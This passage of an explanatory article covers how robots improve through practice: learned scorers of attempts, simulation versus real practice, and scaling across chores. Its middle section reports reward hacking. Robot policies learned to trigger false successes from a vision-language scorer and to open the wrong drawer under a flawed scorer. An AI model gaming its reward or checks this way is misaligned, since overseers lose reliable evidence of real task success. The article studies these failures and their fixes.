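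Gains were also large when the robot had to do the whole job, including picking up the tools. *RL Token* reports that success rose by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie, apparently in percentage points. Success was lower than in tests of the difficult part alone, because mistakes in earlier steps carried over. A person still had to judge every attempt and, during training, decide when to switch to the practised part.

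### Scoring an attempt without an exact checker

If people have to score every attempt, a company can expand practice only as fast as it can hire scorers. Many researchers are therefore training models to watch robots and score their attempts.

Most robot recordings show successes, which makes it hard to teach a scorer what failure looks like. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made examples of failure from recordings of successes. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short so that the robot seemed to stop before finishing. They trained their scorer on about 45,000 examples, each graded from 1 to 5.

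They then let a real robot arm practise two tasks with different scorers. Each practice run was short and allowed at least 85 attempts. The table gives the success rates in 20 trials afterwards.

| Who or what scored the practice | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

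Practice scored by Google's Gemini model hardly helped with the toy, even though Google had trained the model specifically to reason about robots. More accurate scoring clearly led to better learning, but with so few trials, the difference between RoboReward and the human scorer could be due to luck.

Reward hacking happens with robots too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a vision-language model that often scored an assembly task as successful before the robot had finished it. A policy that practised with these scores learned to trigger false successes and never learned the task.

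*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to notice. A simulated robot practised opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a model called Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied exact scores instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

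In an ordinary check, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But in most of the failures, the robot had accomplished very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

A simplified example shows why both outcomes became more common. Before practice, the robot opened the right drawer in about 17% of attempts, opened the wrong one in 14%, and failed in some other way in 69%. Suppose training doubles the weight of anything that looks like an open drawer. The weights become 34, 28 and 69. Dividing each by their total, 131, gives 26% for the right drawer, 21% for the wrong one and 53% for other failures, so the robot opens drawers more often but hasn't learned which one to open.

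Luo and colleagues fixed this by editing the pictures before scoring them. Their program moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its original position in the picture, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned credit. Success then rose by 14.1 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points.

This fix would not work for a shoelace, because a granny knot uses the same lace as a proper bow. If a scorer can't tell the two apart, practice could make both more common.

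Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could judge finished attempts fairly well. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, while random guessing would have succeeded less than half the time. It was much worse at detecting when a robot had moved further from finishing the task. When it compared pairs of moments, it caught 36% of these setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real.

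Liang and colleagues plotted how nine of the models scored a video in which a robot putting away books knocked over the shelf, undoing all its progress. Five models' scores dropped when the shelf fell, but two models' scores ended up higher than before. Many scoring models seem to give higher scores simply because more time has passed. None could indicate that the camera's view was too poor to judge, which is a serious weakness when a robot's fingers hide the knot.

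For now, it is safer to use a general scorer to choose among finished attempts than to reward each movement. The lacing and laundry robots also relied on learned estimates of progress, but the models making those estimates had been trained on the chore each robot was practising, with final outcomes that people had checked.

### Why running suits simulation better than tying laces

Unlike real practice, a simulator can run many robots at once, put a fallen one back on its feet instantly and score every attempt exactly. If it runs 4,000 copies of a robot at normal speed, a policy gets more than five months of practice in an hour.

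Developers commonly train humanoids to run and balance this way. Running suits this training because a race like the sprint at the August 2026 games in Beijing is easy to simulate and score. Simulating it mainly requires the size and mass of the robot's rigid parts, the strength and delay of its motors, and the contact between two feet and a flat, firm track. The manufacturer already knows most of this. The robot earns points for speed and a penalty for falling.

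Developers deal with the remaining uncertainty by varying the simulation, a method called domain randomization. One simulated robot runs on a slippery track, another has weak motors, and a third gets a shove. A policy that stays upright in all these conditions will probably stay upright on a real track, even if nobody has measured the track's friction. A small error in the simulator affects the robot much like another shove, and the policy can correct for it on the next stride.

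Friction matters more in a knot because it is what holds the knot together. The standard formula for a rope wrapped around a post gives a rough idea of how sensitive this is:

largest load the rope can hold = pull on the free end × *e*^(*μφ*)

Here *μ* measures friction and *φ* is the angle of the wrap in radians, about 6.28 for one full turn. With one full turn, the rope can hold 6.6 times the pull on its free end if *μ* is 0.3, and 12.3 times if *μ* is 0.4. A lace is softer than a post, but a small error in simulated friction could still determine whether a half knot stays closed.

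Varying the friction in simulation helps less with shoelaces than with running, because the right movement may depend on the lace. A gentle pull might tighten a smooth lace but leave a rough one loose, so the robot would have to work out which kind it was holding. Cloth also takes far more computation to simulate than two feet on a track, because any part of it can touch any other.

ByteDance decided not to use simulation for shoe lacing because the task is hard to model. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also rely heavily on practice with real robots, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

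Methods from language models also work for handling objects in simulation, where attempts are easy to repeat. RLinf's *πRL* used the group-relative rule and proximal policy optimization to train Physical Intelligence's π0 model in simulators. The model's success rate rose from 38.4% to 78.8% on the ManiSkill3 tasks and from 50.8% to as much as 85.8% on the MetaWorld tasks. These results don't show how much of the skill would carry over to a real robot.

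The clothes-flattening policy in *LaGarNet* is one of the best recent transfers from simulation to a real robot. It succeeded in all 20 attempts with dresses and skirts, but in only seven of 20 with long-sleeved shirts and trousers.

Luo and colleagues directly compared the same skill before and after simulated practice. Practice with exact scores raised their robot's success at opening the drawer from 17% to about 31% in simulation. On a real arm, with no further training, success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% (13 to 24 successes in 120 attempts). About two-thirds of the improvement carried over, but the real robot still failed four times out of five. Robometer's mistakes also carried over. After practice with its scores, the real robot's rate of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

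### From one chore to many

The robots from ByteDance and Physical Intelligence improved substantially after roughly 400 to 2,000 real attempts per task. If 1,000 chores each needed 1,000 attempts, robots would have to make a million attempts. At the speed of Sunday's laundry robot, 100 robots could do this in about 15 days, plus the time for resets. A large company could already afford the robot time, but it would also need people to reset the scenes, judge the attempts and correct some of the mistakes.

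Practice in mathematics also carried over to new problems. DeepSeek's model trained on one collection of problems and got much better at a separate examination. The robots got better at the chores they had practised, but none of these experiments tested whether practising one chore helped with another. For practice to scale as it did in mathematics, robots would have to improve at chores they had never tried, and keep improving as attempts grew from thousands to millions without a matching increase in human help.

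Researchers could use a fairly small experiment to start testing whether practising some tasks helps a robot learn others. They could let one robot practise threading laces, fastening zip ties and knotting rope, then count how many attempts it needed to learn to tie a bow. A second robot would start with the same model and demonstrations but skip the practice. People would judge the bows, so that neither robot could succeed by exploiting flaws in an automated scorer. If the first robot needed far fewer attempts, practice would be building a general skill with cords. If both needed about the same number, companies could still use practice to perfect one chore at a time, but they would have to pay for more practice with every new chore.
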